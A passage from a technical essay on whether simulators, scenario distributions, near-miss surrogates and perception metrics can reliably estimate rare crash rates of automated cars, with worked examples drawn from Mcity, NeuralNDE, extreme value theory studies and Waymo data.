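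The same database would help to measure the tail. I. J. Good published a suitable estimate in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing:

$$\text{share of risk from causes not yet seen} \approx \frac{\text{causes seen exactly once}}{\text{all failures recorded}}$$

In the comparison above, the car with ten causes would have about 1.5 causes seen only once among its 30 failures, which gives 5%, while the car with 100,000 causes would have nearly 30, which gives almost 100%. Both results match the risk that would remain after fixing every cause found, so 30 failures with well-coded causes would be enough to tell the two cars apart.

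The estimate requires failures from one software version, collected as they occur and not selected because they formed a pattern. It also requires a consistent definition of a cause. If analysts treated every school-bus violation as a separate cause because the streets differed, the tail would look heavier than it is. One solution is to count two failures as having the same cause if the same repair prevents both.

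Public crash reports don't yet contain this information in a usable form. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report that Waymo submitted, has separate fields for weather, type of road and the car's movement. But in Platform Aeronaut's copy of another report, on a May 2026 crash in Austin, the police officers directing traffic appear in the written narrative. Researchers would have to extract such factors by hand, as NIST's researchers did for medical device recalls, two thirds of which had too little detail to use.

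## Are scenario distributions and simulators accurate enough for rare events?

To estimate a failure rate, engineers who know every factor behind failures still need to know how often those factors occur together and how the car responds to them. Before deployment, both usually come from a simulator, so any mistake in the assumed operating distribution or the simulated vehicle carries over into the estimated rate. These errors affect importance sampling and any simulation outside a proved region, but not crash counts on the road.

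### How a wrong distribution changes the estimate

Suppose 1% of cut-ins are aggressive, and the car crashes in one in a thousand of those and in no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the same as that of the earlier car that failed only on snow. If the traffic model makes only 0.5% of cut-ins aggressive, the simulated rate is 1 in 200,000, half the true rate. A billion runs would produce about 5,000 crashes and an apparent error of only 1.4%, but they would not correct the bias. Importance sampling would need fewer runs but reach the same wrong figure, because its weights use the assumed distribution.

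Comparing simulated with real traffic can easily miss such a mistake. One common measure is the Hellinger distance between the real distribution P and the simulated distribution Q, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

$$D_H = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2}$$

If we sort cut-ins only into aggressive and ordinary ones, the distance in this example is 0.02. If only 1 in 10,000 cut-ins were dangerous and the model halved that share, the distance would be just 0.002, but the failure rate would still be wrong by a factor of two.

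Recordings contain the least data on these behaviours. The University of Michigan's Mcity test facility based one of its cut-in tests on 11,701 recorded cut-ins, according to Part II of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A behaviour that occurs in 1% of cut-ins would appear about 117 times in that many recordings, and one that occurs in 0.01% would appear about once. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes the largest study of everyday driving, SHRP 2, which recorded 34.5 million miles and found about 7,000 near-crashes. At the 2024 US traffic death rate, an average of 0.4 deaths would occur over that distance.

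### Fitting a traffic model to recorded driving

Engineers usually start with a formula for how drivers follow the car ahead and change lanes, then adjust its settings until simulated speeds and gaps resemble recorded ones. Where recordings don't help, they have to make assumptions. For example, Yang and colleagues took most of the starting conditions for their overtaking scenario from Michigan recordings, but drew one of the two starting gaps uniformly from between 20 and 100 metres.

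These formulas describe drivers who don't crash. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same simulated automated car in two traffic models, with five million 400-metre runs in each. The car never crashed in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator designed to be free of accidents, but it crashed 276 times in a model fitted to the full distribution of recorded behaviour. By the zero-failure bound, the SUMO runs establish with 95% confidence a crash rate below 6 in 10 million runs, and the rate in the other model was about 90 times that limit.

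### NeuralNDE

In 2023, the most advanced attempt to reproduce real crashes was NeuralNDE, a simulation of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes how it works:

1. A neural network predicts the next movements of all vehicles from their last two seconds.
2. If the prediction contains a crash, a second network normally corrects the movements to avoid it.
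3. With a set probability for each type of crash, the simulation skips the correction and lets the crash happen.

The correction is necessary because the first network learned almost entirely from normal driving and, on its own, crashes far too often. To set the probability p of skipping the correction, the researchers ran the simulation, compared its crash rate with the real one, and adjusted p repeatedly:

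$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{real crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}$$

They then adjusted the probabilities for individual crash types in a similar way.

| Statistic | Reported result | Used to set the probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 1.25 per 10,000 km simulated, 1.21 real | Yes |
| Types of crash | Close match | Yes |
| Severity of crashes | Close match | No |
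| Distances between vehicles below 10 metres | Close match | No |
| Time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it | Close match | No |

The agreement on crash rate shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the model could have predicted the rate. The last three rows are better evidence, although the first network learned from recordings of the same roundabout. The researchers also modelled a roundabout in Germany, but checked only normal driving there. They warn that people may drive differently around automated cars, which the recordings can't show.

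### From one roundabout to a road network

The same research group has since simulated the whole of Mcity, including six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* explains that crashes arise there from human error. At each time step, a simulated driver may start to ignore one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers multiply the probability of each kind of error i by a factor I_i and choose the factors so that the simulated frequency of each crash type k comes close to the real one:

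$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

Here A_{k,i} is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k. The formula assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so the researchers limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation, and repeat.

The result was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads in Michigan. This too is a fit, and a loose one, because Mcity is a closed test site with no everyday traffic, and the researchers had no real data for checking its simulated speeds, traffic density or waiting times.

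A simulator can match the human crash rate and still misrepresent what an automated car will encounter. A crash between two cars requires one driver to make an error and the other to fail to avoid it. If simulated drivers made twice as many errors but avoided each other's errors more successfully, the crash rate could stay the same, but an automated car would face twice as many errors as on a real road. Near-miss statistics like those for NeuralNDE help distinguish such a simulator from an accurate one.

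How accurate the traffic model must be depends on the claim. Part II tested the Autoware software in simulated Mcity traffic and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if errors in the traffic model made that estimate ten times too high, Autoware would still have crashed far more often than people do. But if a car is really 20% safer than human drivers, a factor-of-two error could make it look 60% safer or 60% more dangerous.

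### Which conditions occur together

A scenario distribution must also describe how parameters depend on one another. A copula is a function that contains only this dependence, so engineers can estimate it separately from the distribution of each parameter. By a theorem of Abe Sklar from 1959, the joint density of d continuous parameters is

$$f(x_1,\ldots,x_d) = c\bigl(F_1(x_1),\ldots,F_d(x_d)\bigr)\,\prod_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x_i)$$

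where f_i is the density of parameter i alone and F_i(x_i) is the probability that it is at or below x_i. The copula density c equals 1 everywhere if the parameters are independent. Where c is 3, the combination is three times as likely as independence would imply.

A vine copula builds c from pairs of parameters, some conditional on other parameters. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (Lotto, Nagler and Radic, 2022) applied one to drone recordings of a German roundabout. The four parameters were a car's speed, the number of vehicles nearby, the waiting time and the distance to the nearest car. Artificial samples from the fitted model looked much like the recorded data. Four parameters need six pairs, while the eighteen-parameter cut-in would need 153.

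Working with pairs makes the distribution easier to estimate but doesn't remove any dimensions, so the cut-in would still have eighteen parameters and 10¹⁸ cells. A vine copula shows which cells are likely, which helps engineers decide where to test. As a simplification, it assumes that the dependence within a conditional pair stays the same whatever the values of the other parameters.

The choice of copula matters most for rare combinations. Suppose two parameters, such as rain intensity and slipperiness, have a moderate rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of one third). Two standard copulas can both match that correlation, but they disagree about the extremes:

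| Model | Both in their worst 1% | Both in their worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent parameters | 100 per million | 1 per million |
| Gaussian copula | 1,290 per million | 54 per million |
| Gumbel copula | 4,170 per million | 413 per million |

If the car failed only when both parameters were in their worst 0.1%, its estimated failure rate would differ by a factor of nearly eight between the two copulas. A large set of recordings could show which copula is more accurate for two parameters at this level, but not for many parameters or much rarer extremes. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) proposes a more flexible copula and reports promising results on recorded traffic, but a more flexible copula can't make up for missing data. Lotto and colleagues couldn't compare simulated crashes with real ones because their recordings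 contained no crashes.

### What world models add and may omit

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will develop, often in response to the car's actions. Some world models generate camera images, so engineers can test perception and planning together. This is especially useful for end-to-end systems, and Part II suggests adding tools such as NVIDIA's Cosmos to the Mcity tests for these systems. World models can also produce many variations of a recorded scene without anyone writing rules for each road user.

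The way learned simulators are trained makes them less reliable for rare events. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* argues that the most likely future may not be the one that matters for safety. At an unprotected left turn, the way is usually clear, but a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle may determine whether the car can safely accelerate. Training a model to maximize the likelihood of recorded data does little to make it represent that pedestrian accurately. If such pedestrians appear in 1 in 100,000 clips and the model generates them half as often, its average log-likelihood per clip falls by only about 0.000002. Training therefore barely corrects the error, even though the error could halve the estimated failure rate.

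Engineers can show the model more rare events during training, but they must then correct the probabilities. If the model doesn't represent a hazard at all, this correction can't restore it. Recordings also don't show how other drivers would have responded if the car had waited or accelerated instead. *Rethinking World Models* proposes a research direction, training models to preserve whatever might change the car's decision, but doesn't test it.

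Steering a generative model towards crashes doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluation as Evolution* prevents absurd collisions by penalising unrealistic behaviour, but it measures realism by similarity to the training data, which contain few dangerous situations.

### Measured differences between simulation and reality

A simulator can model the car inaccurately even if its traffic is realistic. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator misses a failure that happens in reality, from false alarms, when it reports one that doesn't. Of these studies, 132 directly compared simulation with matching real data. Only 61 measured more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics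 and safety outcomes. They warn that making a simulator more realistic in one respect doesn't show that its tests have the same outcomes as real ones.

The measured disagreements vary in kind as well as in size:

- *NeuroNCAP* (2024) recreated 14 recorded drives as computer-generated images. One driving model detected objects almost equally well in the real and generated images, while another differed by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small gap, but it concerns the original drives, not the dangerous versions that engineers want to generate from them.
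- *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated track tests in simulation, five times each. The paths overlapped considerably, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly.
- Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small robot vehicle with its digital copy on indoor courses and identified conditions under which failures in one kind of test didn't occur in another.
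- Part II drove a real car with Autoware among virtual vehicles at Mcity and saw a variety of crashes, as in the simulation. It doesn't give a crash rate for the track. In both settings, the researchers bypassed perception and told the software where the other vehicles were, so the comparison excludes detection errors.

Engineers at several companies reported similar problems in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They said simulators reproduce materials and reflections poorly, and that the software can change between development and deployment, for instance when engineers compress a network to fit the car's computer. They judged a simulator's accuracy relative to its purpose.

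A simulator must be extremely accurate to estimate how often rare failures happen. Suppose a car fails in one of every million scenarios, and the simulator wrongly reports a failure in one of every 10,000 safe ones. The simulator is right about 99.99% of the time, but a million runs produce about 100 false alarms and one real failure, so the estimated failure rate is about 100 times too high. Engineers can correct this by repeating the roughly 100 reported failures on a track. They can't find missed failures this way, because those could be anywhere among the roughly 999,900 runs that passed.

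### Predictions registered in advance

NeuralNDE and the Mcity simulation matched crash rates that their developers had already used to adjust them. In a stronger test, researchers would fix the traffic model, the simulated vehicle and the software version, publish a predicted crash rate with its margin of error before the fleet's rate is known, and later compare the two. Publishing the prediction first would prevent them from adjusting the model afterwards or reporting only the successes.

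The researchers could first test the traffic model without any automated cars. They could fit it to some roundabouts, then use it to predict how often people crash at others whose crash records they hadn't used. If the model predicted half the true rate, about 18 real crashes would usually be enough to reveal the error.

Comparing a simulator's predicted crash rates with a fleet's actual rates would test the simulated traffic and the simulated vehicle together. At Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, a fleet would have to drive about 26 million miles to have an 80% chance of revealing that a simulator had predicted only half the true rate. For serious injuries, it would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles, six times the distance Waymo has driven. The comparison could therefore soon show whether simulators predict common crashes accurately, but not whether they do so for the rarest and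 most severe ones.

The predictions should cover each city and type of crash separately, because two errors can cancel out in a total. If a model contains half as many aggressive cut-ins as real traffic, but the simulated car is twice as likely as the real one to crash in them, the predicted crash rate will be right despite both errors. Researchers should also state the rate for each type of road and combine these rates according to where the fleet actually drives. Otherwise, a change of routes could make an accurate simulator look inaccurate or hide the errors of a bad one.

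## Do near misses and component scores predict crashes?

Serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet can't soon provide enough data to check a simulator's predictions of them. Engineers can instead use surrogate measures, which are quantities they observe more often than crashes, such as the number of near misses or of pedestrians that a network fails to detect. The five answers also differ on a third question, whether to trust these measures. Safety cases and sampling methods that move towards failure in stages rely heavily on them, but counting crashes doesn't require them.

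The gain in precision is large. The 7,000 or so near-crashes in the SHRP 2 driving study are enough to estimate a rate to within about 1.2%. But the rate that matters is a product:

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{near miss})$$

A count of near misses measures only the first factor. Suppose system A has 200 near misses per million miles and one in 1,000 ends in a crash, while system B has 100 and one in 300 ends in a crash. B then has 0.33 crashes per million miles compared with 0.2 for A, even though B looks twice as safe by its near-miss count.

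### Three ways to measure a near miss

Traffic engineers commonly use three surrogate measures:

- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.
- Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a point on the road and another reaching it.
- Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just prevent contact, or the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap.

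In the earlier cut-in, the other car enters 15 metres ahead and travels 8 metres per second slower. The time to collision is 15/8, about 1.9 seconds, and the required deceleration is 8²/(2 × 15), about 2.1 metres per second squared. After a one-second delay, the figures become 0.9 seconds and 4.6 metres per second squared. Both figures are the same on a dry road and on packed snow, although the car can brake that hard only on the dry road.

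Time to collision can be badly misleading because it is calculated as if both cars will keep their present speeds. If one car follows 5 metres behind another and both travel at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Yet if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car brakes equally hard one second later, they collide after 1.1 seconds. Post-encroachment time does reflect the danger, since the rear car reaches each point on the road only 0.17 seconds after the front car has left it.

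The opposite error happens in queues. A car moving at 1 metre per second, 1.5 metres behind a stationary one, has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. That meets a common threshold for a safety-critical conflict, but the car can stop in time with very gentle braking.

The simple formula also fails at junctions, where paths cross or curve. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version, which takes the distance between the two vehicles' outlines along the direction of their relative motion and divides it by their relative speed.

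### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

A simple way to estimate crashes from near misses is to multiply the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. Extreme value theory replaces this ratio with an estimate based on how close the near misses came to being crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists this as an advantage of the theory, along with its not needing crash data.

Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, applied the theory to right-angle crashes at junctions in Indiana. They divided each recording into 15-minute blocks and looked for the shortest post-encroachment times in each. They then reversed the sign, so that −1 second is more dangerous than −4 seconds, and a value of zero or above means a crash. For the largest value in each block, the theory gives the generalised extreme value distribution:

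$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

G(z) is the probability that the largest value in a block is at most z. The location μ says where the block maxima typically lie, the scale σ how much they vary, and the shape ξ how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. The probability of a crash in a block is then

$$R = 1 - G(0)$$

Adding up R over all the blocks in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

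The extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape. Take a made-up junction with μ = −4 seconds and σ = 0.8, and the 17,651 blocks that Songchitruksa and Tarko count in four years of daylight:

| Shape ξ | Crash probability per block | Crashes in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 119 |
| −0.1 | 0.00098 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the distribution ends exactly at zero, so the model gives a crash zero probability. The standard errors of ξ at the real junctions ranged from 0.06 to 0.23, so eight hours of recording at each junction was often too little to distinguish between such cases.

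The method assumes that danger increases smoothly from near misses to crashes, with no separate cause that produces crashes alone, and that the recorded hours represent the rest of the year. It also assumes that the blocks are independent and follow the same distribution, unless the model describes how they differ. Songchitruksa and Tarko let μ vary with the number of short post-encroachment times and, at some junctions, with traffic volume. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a study of traffic lights that give pedestrians a head start, found that consecutive extreme values were related and modelled them with a Markov chain, in which each value depends on the one before.

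### Predictions compared with real crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko compared their estimates with four years of crash records at twelve junctions. They had dropped four others because these had too few short post-encroachment times. The table shows six of the twelve:

| Junction | Crashes recorded | Crashes estimated | 95% range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87906 | 6 | 6.5 | 0–169 |
| 87909 | 7 | 9.6 | 0–657 |
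| 97901 | 18 | 36 | 0–850 |
| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4–1,981 |
| 97905 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 97911 | 4 | 0 | 0–253 |

The range included the recorded number at nine of the twelve junctions, but mostly because it was so wide. At the other three, the model predicted almost no crashes, but eleven happened. For junction 97905, it predicted that the shortest post-encroachment time in four years would be about 1.8 seconds. Songchitruksa and Tarko attribute the huge estimate for junction 97903 to rush-hour queues, in which slow cars often cross each other's paths with little time between them.

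Near misses can still be useful despite these results. The same report found a statistically significant relationship between the number of short post-encroachment times and the number of crashes, and its simulations suggest that a few weeks of recording would give estimates about as precise as those from three years of crash counts. However, more data would not correct a wrong assumption about the tail.

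*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) found the same lack of precision in data from 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of freeway. It compared the block method with one that uses every value above a threshold. The threshold method used the data better and gave more accurate and reliable estimates, but the estimated crash numbers still varied widely. The study therefore recommends comparing roads by return level, the near-miss value that traffic should exceed once in a given period. Return levels can help rank roads by danger, but they don't provide a failure rate.

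Liu and colleagues tested whether simulated near misses could predict crashes at five junctions in Leeds. They used two traffic models, a conventional one with written rules and a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of driving in 19 countries. Each model simulated an hour of traffic five times per junction. They then fitted a distribution to the tail of the time-to-collision values and compared the resulting crash predictions with three years of police records.

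The learned model's predictions fell within the 95% interval of the recorded crash rate at all five junctions when the researchers fitted each run separately and averaged the results, but at only three when they pooled the runs before fitting. The rule-based model gave zero or invalid predictions at all five, but it used default settings, whereas earlier successful studies had adjusted the same model to each junction.

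Five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intervals were wide. At one junction, the range was 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. A guess of one crash a year, chosen with hindsight, would have had an average error of 0.53, slightly lower than the learned model's 0.61, or 0.56 with pooling. The calculation also treats every hour of the year like the morning rush hour, and police records omit some crashes. Both should make an accurate method predict more crashes than the police recorded, so the agreement may partly come from errors that cancel out.

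The learned model also produced crashes of its own. In this simulator, they were not a smooth continuation of the near misses, which is a reason to doubt the extrapolation. At the most dangerous junction, police had recorded 2.67 crashes a year and the near misses predicted 4.25, but the simulated cars crashed at a rate of 47,304 a year. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rate to training data that contained many near misses but few crashes.

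All three comparisons concern human drivers, but automated cars could have the same problem, because a learned component may fail abruptly where a person would react late. For example, Waymo's first recall of 2025 involved gates and chains. A car that stops comfortably for every gate it detects, but doesn't brake for one it misses, hits that gate without having had any near misses with the others. A company can also reduce its near misses by making its cars keep longer gaps, which wouldn't help them detect a chain.

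### What average precision counts

Component scores are even easier to collect than near misses, because engineers can calculate them from recorded images. The usual score for an object detector is average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that really exist, and recall is the share of real objects that the network reports. If the network reports objects on weaker evidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that relates the two:

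$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

where p(r) is the precision at recall r.

The formula for recall does not include where an object is or what the car is doing. Suppose 20 people are visible, one of them 15 metres ahead in the car's lane and another 80 metres away behind a fence. Missing either one lowers recall by five percentage points. In the tests by Herd and colleagues, YOLOv12 missed about a third of the people in its images. No car could operate if each such miss led to a crash, so the detection rate alone is a poor predictor of the crash rate.

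Planner-aware metrics weight each error by its effect on driving. Engineers run the planner twice, once with the objects that the network detected and once with the true objects, and measure how much the plans differ. If the planner assigns probabilities to several possible manoeuvres, a suitable measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here p_k is the probability of manoeuvre k when the planner is given the true objects, and q_k is its probability when the planner is given the detected ones. Suppose the planner would brake with probability 0.98 if its input included the person ahead, but only 0.05 if the network misses that person. Then D is about 2.8. Missing the person behind the fence doesn't change the plan, so D is 0.

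Measuring how much an error changes the planner's output is closer to what matters for safety, but the result depends on the planner. If a faulty planner ignores pedestrians at the kerb, its plan stays the same when the network misses one, so the metric rates a dangerous error as harmless. A new version of the planner can also change the score of an unchanged network. A large difference between two plans isn't always dangerous, since one might pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right.

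### Injecting errors into a driving system

Nascimento and colleagues measured the effect of perception errors on collisions in their junction experiment, where the automated car had to find a gap between vehicles that had the right of way. Missed objects multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 and phantom objects by 2.2. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

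The same kind of error had very different effects depending on where it occurred. The odds of a collision were 6.1 times those without added errors when the missed or phantom object was the first crossing vehicle, but 0.24 times when it was the third. Turning the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but turning it equally far to the left had no significant effect. An ordinary detection score would give both errors in each pair the same weight. The results support weighting errors by their consequences, although these odds come from one junction and a deliberately simple planner.

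The experiment also tested a surrogate measure, the smallest distance between the automated car and the crossing vehicles. Without added errors, this distance averaged 8.62 metres.

| Probability setting for the error | Odds of a collision, relative to no added errors | Reduction in smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 (not significant) | 1.62 m |
| 5% | 1.00 (not significant) | 1.57 m |
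| 10% | 2.36 | 1.55 m |
| 25% | 3.47 | 1.52 m |
| 50% | 8.53 | 1.77 m |

The odds of a collision rose steeply with the error probability, but the distance hardly changed. Nascimento and colleagues interpret the shorter distances as a loss of safety that counting collisions would miss.

Their own figures make this doubtful. In about half of the runs with injection on, the simulation decided once, at the start, whether an error would occur. Averaged over the five probabilities, only about 18% of those runs contained an error, yet their average distance was 1.73 metres shorter than in the runs with injection off. If the error-free runs had kept the normal distance, the others would have needed to be 9.5 metres closer, which is more than the 8.62 metres available. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed, and it brought the vehicles closer together without a significant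 increase in collisions at the two lowest settings. The average distance was therefore a poor guide to crashes here. Extreme value theory avoids this weakness because it uses only the closest encounters.

### From missed hazards to a crash rate

To turn such results into a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often the car meets a hazard and how often it overlooks one. For each driving condition c, such as fast driving through a junction, let h_c be the number of hazards per hour of total driving, m_c the probability of overlooking one, and k_c the probability that an overlooked hazard ends in a crash. The crash rate from overlooked hazards is

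$$\lambda = \sum_c h_c\,m_c\,k_c$$

A perception score helps to estimate only m_c.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed model of this kind. The simulated car switches at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes state. In each braking state, the car may detect the hazard at once, detect it late or crash.

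In one experiment, the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and otherwise drove perfectly. The modelled probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours was about 0.1%, and that of a minor accident was about 0.12%. The same probability of overlooking a hazard contributed more to serious accidents on open road than at junctions, while the reverse was true for minor accidents, at lower speeds. A single detection score for all conditions would hide these differences.

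The estimated accident probability also depends on how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, which Popov and colleagues say may be impossible to measure accurately. Suppose the car meets 100 hazards an hour. In 9,100 hours, it meets 910,000 hazards and overlooks 910 of them. If the chance of a serious accident in that time is 0.1%, only about one overlooked hazard in 900,000 leads to one. If the true figure were one in 9,000, the car would have about a 10% chance of a serious accident over the same period with the same perception network.

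Popov and colleagues therefore vary the unknown values to see which ones matter. Across their experiments, planning failures after correct detection had the largest effect on safety, but that finding depends on the ranges they chose for those values. They think the model is most useful before deployment, when designers have to decide how often each subsystem may fail. Once a fleet has enough experience to determine its accident rate precisely, counting accidents directly gives a narrower range than feeding the same data into the model.

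### A test across fleets and software versions

Companies could settle much of the question by recording the near-miss rate and component scores for each software version, then checking whether they rise and fall with the injury crashes that follow. They would have to define the measures beforehand, because if they tried many thresholds for time to collision, one would probably match the crash data by chance.

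Such a test needs a lot of driving. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, a software version would have to cover about 45 million miles to have 30 injury crashes, enough to estimate its crash rate with a relative error of 18%. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be enough to test only six versions this way. With six data points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and most differences of less than 18% between versions would be indistinguishable from random variation.

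Data from several fleets would provide more data points and show whether a measure works for more than one design. Other companies would first have to publish their mileage, as Waymo does, and measure near misses in the same way. The comparison must also account for where the cars drive. Dense traffic produces more near misses and more crashes, so the two could rise together from city to city even if neither can be used to tell which software is safer. Comparing software versions on the same streets would avoid this problem.

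A measure that passes this test would be a reasonable substitute for counting injury crashes, and could give a warning within days of a software update. The test would not show that the measure predicts deaths, because Waymo's three serious crashes are too few to establish a correlation.
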